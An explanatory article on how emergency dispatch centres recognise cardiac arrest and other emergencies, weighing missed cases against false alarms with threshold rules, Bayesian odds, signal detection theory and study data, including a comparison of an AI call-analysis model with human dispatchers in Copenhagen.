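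Sepsis is hard to recognise even in person. In *Early Identification of Sepsis by Emergency Medical Services*, ambulance crews recorded a suspicion of sepsis for only two of the 12 patients who had it. Many patients never reach a dispatcher. *Dispatch and prehospital transport for acute septic patients* (Pedersen, Henriksen and colleagues, 2017) found that 63% of patients with severe sepsis at one Danish hospital in 2010 and 2011 had arrived without an ambulance.

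### Different complaints in one service

These studies use different reference standards, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) provides a better comparison because it applied one standard to 6,416 dispatches around Tampere, Finland. It compared the dispatcher's priority with how urgent the case proved once the crew had seen the patient.

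| Dispatcher's category | Dispatches | Urgent dispatches that proved non-urgent | Urgent patients who got an urgent dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 51 | 8% | 44 of 44 (100%) |
| Poisoning | 224 | 50% | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| Breathing difficulty | 407 | 72% | 53 of 63 (84%) |
| Stroke | 306 | 74% | 65 of 67 (97%) |
| Fall | 882 | 79% | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Chest pain | 631 | 80% | 105 of 110 (95%) |
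| General weakness | 984 | 81% | 26 of 44 (59%) |

The table groups calls by the dispatcher's label, not the final diagnosis. A stroke filed under "fall" counts as a fall, which helps explain why the stroke row looks so much better than the 77% in Oslo. Dispatchers did well on calls they had given an alarming label, such as stroke or chest pain, but worse on falls and general weakness, the two largest categories. An unrecognised stroke, infection or internal injury could easily be filed under either of these.

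The over-triage figures also depend on what "urgent" means. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, object to studies that merge several levels of urgency. They add that it may take a proper examination to show that a patient who sounds at risk on the phone is stable. They maintain the Medical Priority Dispatch System, so they have an interest in the matter, but the Finnish data partly support them. In those data, 45% of dispatches at the highest level proved non-urgent, compared with 75% at the level below.

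### Drowning and opioid overdose

Some emergencies go unreported because bystanders don't realise anything is wrong. In the 1970s, the American lifeguard Frank Pia filmed non-swimmers getting into trouble at a New York beach. They seldom shouted or waved. They stayed upright, pressed down on the water with their arms and struggled at the surface for about 20 to 60 seconds before going under. To a bystander, a drowning person can look as if they are playing or treading water. Pia's films show the signs of drowning, but not how often bystanders miss them.

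An opioid overdose can look like sleep. Opioids such as heroin and fentanyl slow the breathing and can stop it. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the signs include very small pupils, loss of consciousness, slow or weak breathing, gurgling sounds, and cold or discoloured skin. A friend who hears gurgling may take it for snoring and leave the person to sleep it off, much as callers mistake agonal breathing for a sign of life. When people can't tell whether someone is high or has overdosed, the agency advises them to treat it as an overdose. This makes sense because naloxone, the drug that reverses the effects of opioids, does little harm to someone who has not taken any.

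Dispatchers can make a similar mistake. In the Finnish data, 12 of the 54 urgent poisonings got a non-urgent dispatch, though the category covers all kinds of poisoning.

### Why one threshold or one set of questions won't do

Three properties explain much of the difference in how these emergencies are misjudged: how visible the signs are, how common harmless look-alikes are, and how fast harm comes.

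| Emergency | Visibility of the signs | Harmless look-alikes | Speed of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | Clear if someone checks the breathing, but gasping misleads | Few | Minutes |
| Drowning | Easy to overlook | Very common: other people in the water | Seconds to minutes |
| Opioid overdose | Looks like sleep | Common: sleep, drunkenness | Minutes once breathing fails |
| Stroke | Speech often noticed, face less so | Common | Minutes to hours |
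| Major injury | Accident obvious, internal damage hidden | Common, especially after traffic accidents | Minutes to hours |
| Heart attack | Pain usually reported, but absent in about a quarter | Very common | Usually hours, but an arrest can come suddenly |
| Sepsis | Vague | Very common: ordinary infections | Hours to days |

A single alarm threshold would not suit both heart attacks and sepsis. If a service raised the alarm whenever the probability of a particular emergency exceeded 10%, chest pain alone would put a patient close to the threshold, since about one in ten patients with chest pain has a heart attack. But the same threshold would miss most cases of sepsis. Loots and colleagues tested a computer model that estimated each patient's risk from the triage call. With a 4% threshold, it caught only 43% of the patients who became severely ill or died. Lowering the threshold to 1%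 raised this to 82%, but more than 95% of the alerts were then false. With a 1% threshold for heart attacks, the service would send a fast ambulance to almost everyone with chest pain.

How quickly harm develops determines how long someone can gather evidence before acting. A nurse assessing a possible infection can ask more questions, ring back in an hour or arrange for a doctor to visit. A lifeguard who is unsure about a swimmer has to go and check immediately, which takes little effort.

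Different emergencies also need different questions. Asking whether the patient is awake and breathing normally can reveal a cardiac arrest and many overdoses, but 87.5% of the Bergen stroke patients were awake when they reached hospital. Questions about face, arms and speech would have missed some strokes too, since 22% of the patients had none of these signs. Asking about every condition in turn would delay help for a patient in cardiac arrest, so protocols branch according to the main complaint after the opening questions on consciousness and breathing. If the caller says her father has fallen, the dispatcher may follow the questions for injuries and never ask about his speech.

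Software that listens to the call could check for every condition at once, whichever branch the dispatcher has taken. But each check would add false alarms. If seven independent detectors each had a specificity of 98%, at least one would go off in about 13% of calls where none of the conditions was present.

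## How many false alarms is one caught emergency worth?

*Dispatch Diagnosis of Cardiac Arrest (BLS)*, written for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) by Drennan, Geri and colleagues (2019), tells dispatch centres to minimise missed cardiac arrests and tolerate some false alarms, but doesn't say how many. The acceptable number depends on how much good a dispatcher does by acting on a real arrest and how much harm by acting on a false alarm.

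### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Let B be the benefit of acting if they are, and H the harm of acting if they are not. A dispatcher who acts gains B with probability p and causes H with probability 1 − p, so acting is better than not acting when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

If B is 99 times H, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, and the centre should accept up to 99 false alarms to catch one arrest. If B is nine times H, the threshold rises to 10% and the limit falls to nine.

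Only the ratio of B to H matters, so nobody has to put a price on a life. The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the ratio from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the same way, every dispatch centre's threshold implies a ratio of B to H, even if nobody there has ever discussed one.

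B is an improvement in the chance of survival rather than a whole life, because most people in cardiac arrest die even when the dispatcher recognises it. Maier and colleagues cite a South Korean study in which survival rose from 7.1% to 9.4% after telephone CPR was introduced. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other improvements may have contributed to the rise. However, the gain for each patient who actually received telephone CPR could also be larger than the average.

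B also shrinks with every minute the dispatcher spends gathering evidence. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors two thresholds for choosing between acting and finding out more. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, treat without testing. In between, a test is worth doing. A dispatcher's test is another question, which takes a few seconds. The simple rule above applies once no further question is worth the time.

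### How the base rate enters

The probability p depends on how common arrests are and on what the dispatcher has heard. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up in arrests than in other calls.

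*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) provides data for this calculation. Over 16 months in 2018 and 2019, an AI model analyzed the audio of 169,049 emergency calls in Copenhagen. It re-estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second and registered a suspected arrest when the estimate passed a set threshold. The calls included 1,110 arrests, not counting those that happened in front of an ambulance crew. Before a call was heard, the odds that it involved an arrest were therefore 1 to 151.

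The dispatchers suspected an arrest in 77.5% of arrests (their sensitivity) and in 0.4% of other calls (a specificity of 99.6%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 194. Multiplying 194 by 1/151 gives odds of about 1.3 to 1, or a probability of 56%. The model had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, so its likelihood ratio was about 33, which gives odds of about 0.22 to 1, or a probability of 18%. Apart from rounding, these results match the positive predictive values that Blomberg and colleagues report, 55.8% for dispatchers and 17.8% for the model.

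If arrests were ten times rarer, the predictive values would fall to about 11% and 2%, so a model that works acceptably on emergency calls could be useless where arrests are much less common.

An 18% chance of an arrest is still far above the example's 1% threshold, so if B is 99 times H, someone should act on the average alert from the Copenhagen model. But a centre can't use that average to decide whether to prefer the model's judgement to its dispatchers', because many of the model's correct alerts are for arrests that the dispatchers recognise anyway.

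### The price of 83 more arrests

Suppose the centre had let the model make the decision instead of the dispatchers. The published percentages imply the following numbers.

| | Dispatchers | AI model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised, of 1,110 | 860 | 943 | 83 more |
| Arrests missed | 250 | 167 | 83 fewer |
| False alarms, of 167,939 other calls | 672 | 4,366 | about 3,700 more |

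The model would have caught one more arrest roughly every six days and raised seven or eight more false alarms every day, or about 44 for each additional arrest. Only 2.2% of the additional alarms would have been real, compared with 17.8% of all the model's alarms.

The exchange is worthwhile if B is more than 44 times H. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives a formula for such comparisons, called net benefit, which weights false alarms by the odds at the threshold and subtracts them from true detections. The same accuracy figures can favor either the dispatchers or the model, depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 1%, 99 false alarms cancel out one detection. The dispatchers' 860 detections are reduced to a score of 853 and the model's 943 to 899, so the model scores higher. At a threshold of 5%, only 19 false alarms cancel out a detection, and the dispatchers score higher,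 with 825 to the model's 713.

A centre would more plausibly keep its dispatchers and have them act on every alert as well. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that this would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more ambulances driving with lights and sirens, a rise of 2.7% from 56,449 to 57,968. The increase is much smaller than the 4,283 false alerts because dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac arrest response to 2,764 of those patients. The 2.7% may understate the burden, since Copenhagen also sends a vehicle with a doctor to suspected arrests, and it has fewer of those than ambulances.

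The 54 and the 83 are inconsistent. Dispatchers who also acted on every alert would catch all the arrests that either they or the model recognised, so on the same calls they should gain at least 83. The 54 seems to come from a smaller group, the 654 model-flagged arrests that remained after exclusions in a randomised trial (covered in a later section). Dispatchers missed 22 of these in one arm and 32 in the other. The 83 comes from all 1,110 arrests. Dividing 1,519 by 54 gives 28 extra ambulances per additional arrest caught, but this ratio is probably too high, because the exclusions removed about 300 correctly flagged arrests while the ambulance figure still covers all the false alerts.

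### Is the model better at telling arrests apart?

The model may have higher sensitivity than dispatchers because it is better at distinguishing cardiac arrests from other calls, or only because it raises the alarm on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, can separate these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each call provides some amount of evidence for an arrest, which can be placed on a single scale. Calls without an arrest form a bell curve at the lower end, and arrests form another bell curve higher up. The curves overlap, and the listener raises the alarm whenever the evidence passes a threshold somewhere on the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d-prime. It measures how well the listener can tell the two kinds of call apart, wherever they put the threshold:

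d-prime = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the Copenhagen dispatchers, this is 0.76 + 2.65, or about 3.4. For the model, it is 1.04 + 1.94, or about 3.0.

By this measure, the model was slightly worse than the dispatchers at telling arrests from other calls. It caught more arrests because its threshold was lower, at 1.9 standard deviations above the average non-arrest call compared with 2.7 for the dispatchers. The theory predicts that the dispatchers would have recognised about 93% of arrests if they had accepted as many false alarms as the model, and that the model would have recognised about 63% if it had been as strict as the dispatchers.

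These predictions depend on both bell curves having the same width. Arrest calls may vary more than others, from a caller who says "he's dead" to one who describes snoring. If the curve for arrests were about 2.5 times as wide as the other, the dispatchers and the model would be equally good at telling arrests from other calls, and if it were wider still, the model would be better. A difference that large seems unlikely, but the published figures can't rule it out because they give only one threshold for each of them.

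D-prime also depends on how many of the calls are obviously not arrests, like those about broken wrists. Suppose that 90% of the Copenhagen calls without an arrest were this easy and caused no false alarms. On the remaining 10%, specificity would be 96% for dispatchers and 74% for the model, and d-prime would fall to 2.5 and 1.7, widening the dispatchers' lead.

The model and the dispatchers also weren't independent, because the model analysed answers to questions that the dispatchers had chosen to ask, and the dispatchers saw some of the model's alerts. A model with a lower d-prime can still help if it detects arrests that dispatchers miss. But if a centre only wants higher sensitivity, it could try lowering its dispatchers' threshold before buying software. One-question protocols, which the next section describes, are one attempt to do this.

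In June 2023, an expert committee in Québec reviewed how urgently ambulances should respond to each dispatch code, upgrading 102 codes and downgrading 24. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin et al., 2025) compared dispatchers' priorities with paramedics' later assessments in 96,099 dispatches around Québec City. Between 2022 and 2023, sensitivity for urgent patients rose from 94.4% to 95.5% and specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%. D-prime, which measures how well dispatch tells urgent patients from others wherever the threshold is set, rose only from 0.93 to 0.94, so the committee had changed the threshold without improving discrimination.

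By these figures, the region made about 11 more urgent dispatches to non-urgent patients for each additional urgent patient it caught. Scott and colleagues criticised this study for merging different levels of urgency. Their criticism applies more to the very low specificity than to the change from one year to the next, because the researchers merged the levels the same way each year.

### Harm from unneeded chest compressions

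H has several parts, and the best-studied is injury from chest compressions. White and colleagues investigated it in King County, Washington, in *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2010). Dispatchers there began CPR instructions for 1,700 adults, of whom 762 (45%) were not in cardiac arrest. Bystanders gave compressions to 313 of these 762, and the researchers could establish what happened to 247. Of these, 29 had some discomfort and six had an injury that CPR had probably or possibly caused, including five with a fracture.

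The most recent international review found even less harm. Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, combined five studies of 1,031 patients from the United States, Japan and Singapore. Nine patients (fewer than 1%) had injuries or possible complications, and 24 had symptoms such as chest pain. The studies reported no deaths attributed to the compressions.

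The true injury rate is probably higher than 1%. That figure is a share of all the patients in the review, including those whose outcomes were unknown, and the review's table lists fewer injuries from King County than White and colleagues reported. Only White and colleagues telephoned patients afterwards. The other studies relied on records, which can miss a cracked rib that starts to hurt the next day. Nearly half of people who receive CPR for a real arrest have rib fractures, though they usually get compressions for longer, often from a machine, while most patients in the review had them for less than five minutes. None of the studies focused on frail older people, whose ribs break more easily. Williamson and colleagues rated the evidence as very low certainty.

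Even at the King County rate, where about 2% of people who received unneeded compressions had a fracture, the harm would be small compared with the benefit. Telephone CPR may raise survival by about two percentage points. If so, a hundred recognised arrests would lead to two more survivors, and a hundred false alarms with compressions to two fractures. If injury were the only harm, B would exceed 99H for anyone who considers a death more than 99 times as bad as a fracture. Most people would probably set the ratio much higher, which supports a threshold for telephone CPR of 1% or lower.

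Many of these patients also needed an ambulance. Across the five studies, 61 of the 1,031 patients died in hospital from the condition that made them collapse. In the Singapore study, a quarter of the patients who received CPR on a dispatcher's instructions without being in arrest died within 30 days. In a Milwaukee study, about half of such patients went to intensive care. Some may have had a brief arrest that ended before the crew arrived, in which case the compressions could have helped.

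### What an unneeded ambulance costs

An urgent dispatch puts the crew and other road users at risk. The *Joint Statement on Red Light and Siren Operations* (2023), from NAEMSP (a US association of emergency physicians) and several other professional bodies, cites 1,579 injuries from ambulance crashes in 2009 and notes that most crashes happen with lights and sirens on. That alone doesn't show that using them causes crashes, since ambulances may do much of their driving with them on.

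Crash rates are more informative. Researchers who analysed 19 million US emergency responses from 2016 found 5.4 crashes per 100,000 journeys to the scene with lights and sirens, compared with 4.6 without. On the way to hospital, the rates were 17.1 with lights and sirens and 7.0 without. The study counted only crashes that delayed the ambulance. *Driving the ambulance*, a review, cites one study that found a higher risk with lights and sirens and another that did not.

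At the US rate, the 1,519 additional ambulances in Copenhagen would have had 0.08 crashes on the way to the patient, or about one every 16 years. Near misses are much more common. *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During “Blue-light” Driving* (Prohn and Herbig, 2023) reports 2,048 potentially critical situations in 1,125 minutes of video from German ambulances, nearly two a minute. Still, crashes seem to be a small part of H for any single false alarm. Centres can make it smaller by using sirens less often. Sirens don't save a clinically significant amount of time, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *New Guidance on Emergency Medical Services Use of Lights and Siren* (2024), although cardiac arrest may be an exception.

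A more serious harm is delay for the next patient, who may have to wait for an ambulance from further away. *Using machine learning to assess the extent of busy ambulances* (Næss, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) measured this delay in 216,787 acute incidents in Central Norway. For each incident, the researchers estimated which ambulances would normally have responded and how likely they were to be busy. They then compared incidents in the same neighbourhood and year. The average probability of a busy ambulance was 26.7%, and each rise of ten percentage points was associated with a delay of 0.60 minutes.

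The delay was 0.42 minutes where more than two ambulances were likely to respond and 1.20 minutes where only one was. Extrapolating from an ambulance that is certainly free to one that is certainly busy suggests a delay of about 4 minutes in the first case and 12 in the second. The researchers had no patient data, so they couldn't tell whether the delays affected the sickest people.

An invented example puts this harm on the same scale as B. Suppose a false alarm occupies an ambulance for an hour, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone nearby has an emergency in that hour in which each minute's delay lowers their chance of survival by half a percentage point. If the area has several ambulances, the delay is four minutes, which lowers that person's chance of survival by two percentage points. The expected harm of the false alarm, H, is a hundredth of that, or 0.02 points. If B is two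 percentage points, it is 100 times H. If the area has only one ambulance, the delay is 12 minutes, so H is three times as large and B is about 33 times H.

On these assumptions, replacing the dispatchers' judgement with the Copenhagen model's would be worthwhile in the first area but not in the second, because B must be more than 44 times H. This result depends on the invented figure of 1 in 100, which a service could replace with one from its own records. The calculation also counts every false alarm as an extra ambulance journey, but in Copenhagen only about a third of the false alerts would have changed the response.

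### Why the threshold should rise when the service is overloaded

The harm from a false alarm varies, even within one service. Sending an ambulance to the wrong patient rarely delays help for anyone else when several ambulances are free, but it probably will when nearly all of them are busy.

Waiting times rise much faster than the number of calls. In a service with ten ambulances, calls might arrive at random and each occupy an ambulance for an hour on average. At five calls an hour, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 0.4 minutes for a free ambulance, and at six the wait is 1.5 minutes. At eight calls an hour the average wait is 12 minutes, and at nine it is 40. One extra false alarm an hour therefore adds about a minute to the average wait on a quiet day and nearly half an hour on a busy one. Real services send ambulances to the most urgent patients first, which protects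 those patients as long as the dispatcher has recognised how urgent they are.

Full hospitals keep ambulances occupied for longer, because a crew can't leave until the hospital has taken over its patient. Feldmeier, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns in California Ambulance Patient Offload Times*, found that handovers took an average of 42.8 minutes across 5.9 million ambulance arrivals. In Queensland, Australia, *The Association Between Access Block And Ambulance Ramping* found that longer handovers were associated with slower responses to new emergencies. A false alarm that ends in a trip to hospital therefore occupies an ambulance for longer when fewer ambulances are available.

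In the example where B is 99 times H, doubling H raises the threshold from 1% to about 2%, and the Copenhagen model would still just be worth its false alarms. If H tripled, the threshold would be about 3% and the model would no longer be worth them. An alert threshold set at a quiet time can therefore be too low hours later if H has risen.

This argument applies to sending ambulances and much less to telephone CPR. Bystander compressions don't occupy an ambulance, though coaching the caller occupies a dispatcher. Compressions also matter more when the ambulance will be late, so B may rise. An overloaded service could therefore require stronger evidence before sending a second vehicle while still starting CPR on slight suspicion, but its system would need a separate threshold for each decision.

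A service can also reduce over-triage by getting better evidence before it sends anyone. Ambulance services in England once had to reach about half of their callers within eight minutes. According to the Journal of Paramedic Practice's *What's next for England's ambulance services*, services would send several vehicles to one patient, then cancel those that wouldn't arrive first. A paramedic in a response car could spend a whole day driving between calls without reaching a patient.

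From 2015, pilot ambulance services asked a few questions to pick out the most urgent calls immediately and gave dispatchers more time to assess the rest. *Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compared these services with others that hadn't changed. It estimated that the new approach could free 10,243 vehicle responses a week across England, and recommended limiting the longer assessment to 240 seconds. Response times for the most serious calls improved slightly.

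In most of the services, dispatchers identified about 75% of the most urgent calls and cardiac arrests before the full questioning began. The change could have made the other 25% wait longer for an ambulance. Turner and colleagues found no serious incidents linked to the change, but they relied on weekly reports from the services. Staff may not report a patient who died after a delay if most such patients die anyway.

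## Which changes to the questions have improved recognition?

Dispatch centres have tried two ways to recognise more cardiac arrests. Dispatchers can act on weaker evidence, which also produces more false alarms, or get better evidence from the caller, which may reduce both missed arrests and false alarms. The most promising change is to ask callers to feel or count the patient's breaths instead of judging whether the breathing is normal. The evidence for it comes mostly from before-and-after studies, in which the effect of other improvements can be mistaken for the effect of the new question.

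### Dropping the breathing question

Most missed arrests involve a misleading answer about breathing, so a centre could stop asking about it and start telephone CPR for anyone who is unconscious. *Increasing bystander CPR* (Orpet, Riesenberg and colleagues, 2015) estimates what would have happened if dispatchers had asked only about consciousness in 679 calls from King County, Washington. The dispatchers had used the standard two questions and established that the patient was unconscious, and nobody had started CPR.

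| | Both questions | Consciousness only |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised, of 135 | 121 (90%) | 135 (100%) |
| False alarms, of 544 other unconscious patients | 164 (30%) | 544 (100%) |

The single question would have identified 14 more cardiac arrests and raised 380 more false alarms, about 27 for each additional arrest. It would also have saved a median of 14 seconds, in calls where the first compression came after 148 seconds.

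A rule that treats every unconscious patient as an arrest was certain to find 100% of the arrests in this sample, which contained only patients whom dispatchers had coded as unconscious. The comparison left out another 37 arrests because the dispatcher had first coded the patient as conscious, and dropping the breathing question would not help those patients.

Orpet and colleagues doubt that the exchange is worthwhile, because even rare injuries would add up if many countries adopted the rule. But their own figures give some reason to disagree. The low risk of injury seems to justify telephone CPR when the chance of arrest is above 1%, and 14 of the 394 patients (3.6%) whom dispatchers judged to be breathing normally were in arrest. Callers also filter out some false alarms. They gave compressions to 79% of the patients whom dispatchers correctly recognised as being in arrest but to only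 52% of the false alarms, perhaps because some of the remaining false-alarm patients moved or woke up.

A better objection is that the dispatcher would coach compressions when the patient needed something else. Among the patients who were not in arrest, the most common diagnosis was overdose (20%), followed by fainting (10%). By asking about breathing, the dispatcher may find out which of these patients are breathing well and which are about to stop breathing.

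### Treating doubtful breathing as absent

A less drastic change keeps the breathing question but counts more answers as a "no". Fukushima, Imanishi and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of a dispatch-instruction protocol for cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, tested this with four fire departments in Nara, Japan. They had first reviewed three years of reports to learn how callers described breathing in cardiac arrests. Under the new protocol, dispatchers were to assume that an unresponsive patient was in cardiac arrest if the caller described the patient as not breathing, breathing weakly, snoring weakly or not breathing normally, or couldn't tell.

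Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 59% of 69 layperson-witnessed cardiac arrests in the eight months before the change, and in 77% of 71 in the eight months after it. Bystander CPR rose from 46% to 62%, though that increase could be due to chance.

The researchers also recorded how callers described 143 unresponsive patients who were not in arrest.

| Caller's description of the breathing | Witnessed arrests (71) | Not in arrest (143) |
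|---|---|---|
| Not breathing | 40 (56%) | 17 (12%) |
| Weak, uncertain, weak snoring or not normal | 26 (37%) | 54 (38%) |
| Normal, normal snoring or "difficulties" | 5 (7%) | 72 (50%) |

Counting the first two rows as arrests gives a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 50%, which is how the protocol would have performed if dispatchers had always followed it. In practice they gave CPR instructions to 77% of the patients in arrest and 31% of the others, so they still used some judgement. The specificity is low partly because the sample included only unresponsive patients. Another Japanese study reported a specificity of 99.6% for the standard two questions, but it included every patient who travelled by ambulance.

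The doubtful descriptions were about equally common in both groups, so hearing one barely changes the probability that an unresponsive patient is in arrest. The new protocol mostly lowered the threshold for treating a call as an arrest. This was still a better trade-off than dropping the question. In King County, one in five unconscious patients was in arrest. At that rate, treating the doubtful descriptions as arrests would produce about four false alarms for each additional arrest recognized, compared with 27 for asking only about consciousness.

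Bystanders in Nara gave compressions to 14 patients who were not in cardiac arrest, and the hospital doctors reported no harm. Fukushima and colleagues could not measure whether the protocol made dispatchers faster, because the fire departments restricted access to the recordings.

### Giving the caller something to do

The question "Is he breathing normally?" requires a judgement that most people have never had to make. Some centres now have the caller put a hand on the patient's abdomen instead and report whether it moves. In some versions, the dispatcher also times the gap between breaths. A healthy adult at rest breathes about every three to five seconds, so a ten-second gap is a warning sign even if the caller is sure that the patient is breathing.

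Singapore's national call centre replaced the breathing question with this instruction in 2018. Ong, Arulanandam and colleagues (2020), in *Is your unconscious patient in cardiac arrest?*, compared 231 calls about unconscious patients before the change with 282 after it. Sensitivity rose from 40% to 75% and specificity from 75% to 88%. Lowering the threshold for identifying an arrest would not, by itself, have raised both, because it increases false alarms as well as correct identifications. The dispatchers' d-prime, which measures how well they tell arrests from other calls, rose from about 0.4 to 1.8.

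Dispatchers followed the new instruction in only half of their calls in the second period. In those calls, Ong and colleagues found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, since dispatchers may have skipped it in the hardest calls, such as those with a panicking caller or one who couldn't reach the patient. The comparison covers only 31 days and, judging by the percentages, about 130 arrests. The starting sensitivity of 40% was unusually low, so other centres have less to gain.

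The check may also delay compressions. The median time to the first compression was 199.5 seconds with the hand on the abdomen and 167 seconds without it, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. If a patient loses 7–10% of their chance of survival each minute, a delay of half a minute reduces that chance by perhaps 4–5%. Singapore could accept this because it nearly doubled the share of arrests it recognised. A centre that already recognises nine arrests in ten would delay help for many patients to recognise a few more arrests.

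The Paris Fire Brigade has used the method for longer. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest phone detection* (Travers, Jost and colleagues, 2014) examined 82 arrests from the second half of May 2012 that a dispatcher could have detected. Dispatchers recognised 61% of them. They missed none when they followed the local procedure, which included the hand on the abdomen and measuring the breathing rate. The misses mattered because 47% of the patients with unrecognised arrests reached hospital with a beating heart, compared with 18% of those with recognised arrests.

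*Improving emergency call detection of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrests* (Derkenne, Jost and colleagues, 2020) followed the same service through four 15-day samples up to 2018. Dispatchers recognised 54% of detectable arrests in the first sample and 93% in the last, and telephone CPR rose from 51% to 84%. Calls in which the dispatcher used the hand check had 89 times the odds of recognition. Much of that association may exist because dispatchers who already suspect an arrest are more likely to check the breathing carefully. The check was also part of a wider programme to improve the handling of arrests, so we can't attribute the whole rise to it.

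Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that recognition ranged from 61% to 93% in studies of the hand-on-abdomen method. Both figures come from Paris. The lower one was measured in a service where many dispatchers weren't yet using the method properly, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works.

Counting breaths follows the same logic. In a US study of 962 patients described by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, dispatchers used it only when the caller said that the patient was breathing or wasn't sure. The caller put the phone near the patient's mouth, and the breaths were counted aloud. Recognition rose from 72% to 81%. Callers who said "no" went straight to CPR instructions, so the check could delay only the doubtful calls, whereas Singapore's version replaced the question for everyone.

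Some protocols add a check only where a particular mistake is likely. A 2021 review by Kirby and colleagues cites a UK study in which recognition improved after the Medical Priority Dispatch System added a question about regular breathing to its script for seizures. Asking the caller to lay the patient on the floor before checking the breathing has been less successful. Recognition ranged from 75% to 90% under protocols in Belgium and the Czech Republic that include this step, but researchers in both countries found no improvement after introducing such a protocol, and a second Belgian team identified moving the patient as an obstacle.

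### Using the existing questions properly

A centre may gain as much from getting dispatchers to use their existing protocol as from changing its questions. In *Assessment of a quality improvement programme to improve telephone dispatchers’ accuracy*, Gram, Præst and colleagues studied dispatchers in the Region of Southern Denmark, who often didn't use their criteria-based protocol. After training to follow it strictly on every call, with pop-up reminders on their screens, they recognised 93% of cardiac arrests, up from 82%. The programme taught the "No, No, Go" rule, which is to send an ambulance immediately if the patient is not awake and not breathing normally. According to Kirby and colleagues, dispatchers recognised arrests faster even though they didn't ask the key questions any sooner, perhaps because they acted on the answers more quickly.

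Asking the questions doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In a Finnish study, dispatchers followed the protocol on consciousness and breathing in only 52% of calls, and they were no more likely to recognise an arrest when they followed it than when they didn't. In the Swedish audit described earlier, dispatchers had covered breathing in nearly all the calls they misjudged.

Asking about abnormal breathing may partly explain why some dispatch services recognise more cardiac arrests than others. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* compares about 200 arrests in each of three capitals, all cases where nobody had started CPR before the call. Dispatchers recognised 71% in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo, and only Oslo's dispatchers asked about abnormal breathing in most calls. But Stockholm did better than Copenhagen even though its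 dispatchers didn't ask in most calls either, and the three services differ in other ways.

Dispatchers also get little practice with cardiac arrests. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite research in which dispatchers who had handled more than four in six years were better at recognising them. Simulated calls can provide some of the missing experience. Kirby and colleagues found one randomised trial, with 128 US dispatchers, and cite it as evidence that simulation training improves recognition. In Norway, a programme of simulation, teaching and feedback cut the share of calls in which dispatchers misinterpreted agonal breathing from 25% to 10%, and the median time to the first compression from 3.3 to 2.8 minutes.

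Even a short lesson might help. In *Multi-centre implementation of an Educational program*, Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues (2021) describe a plan to show dispatchers at ten Canadian sites a 20-minute video about agonal breathing. In their Ottawa pilot, bystander CPR rose by 12.9 percentage points and survival by 8.4 points. Other changes in Ottawa, or chance, probably account for much of the rise in survival, because when several Ontario centres introduced telephone CPR itself, survival among 6,494 patients rose by only about one point, from 4.1% to 5.2%.

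### How the wording changes the answer

Small differences in wording affect what callers tell the dispatcher. In 188 cardiac arrest calls handled with the scripted system, callers were more likely to give a brief report rather than a story when the dispatcher asked "what's happened" instead of "what happened". Reports took 9 seconds and stories took 18, and dispatchers sent an ambulance 8 seconds sooner when the caller gave a report.

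When a dispatcher asks whether a patient is breathing, a qualified "yes" can be a warning sign of cardiac arrest. In *‘She's sort of breathing’*, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018) analysed 176 Australian cardiac arrest calls, choosing roughly equal numbers of recognised and missed arrests. When dispatchers asked about breathing, 113 callers said yes, but 50 of them added something, as in "yes but gasping". Dispatchers often didn't follow this up, and they missed 32 of those 50 arrests. More than a third of the 87 missed arrests in the sample came with a qualified "yes" that could have prompted another question. A centre could train dispatchers to check further whenever a caller qualifies a "yes", without changing the script.

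Fast opening questions can cut these additions short. England's ambulance services now open calls with quick questions like those in the pilots described earlier. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examined the openings of 38 calls about patients who were alive when the call began but later had a cardiac arrest. In half of them, the caller tried to explain the emergency while the dispatcher was still asking the questions.

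In one call, the dispatcher asked whether the patient was breathing normally. The caller paused, said "yes, well" and began to explain that the patient had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The dispatcher interrupted to ask whether the patient was awake. The dispatcher had taken the "yes" as the answer to the breathing question, and the protocol might not return to it. Kirby and colleagues deliberately included calls that dispatchers may have triaged badly, so their study shows how information gets lost but not how often.

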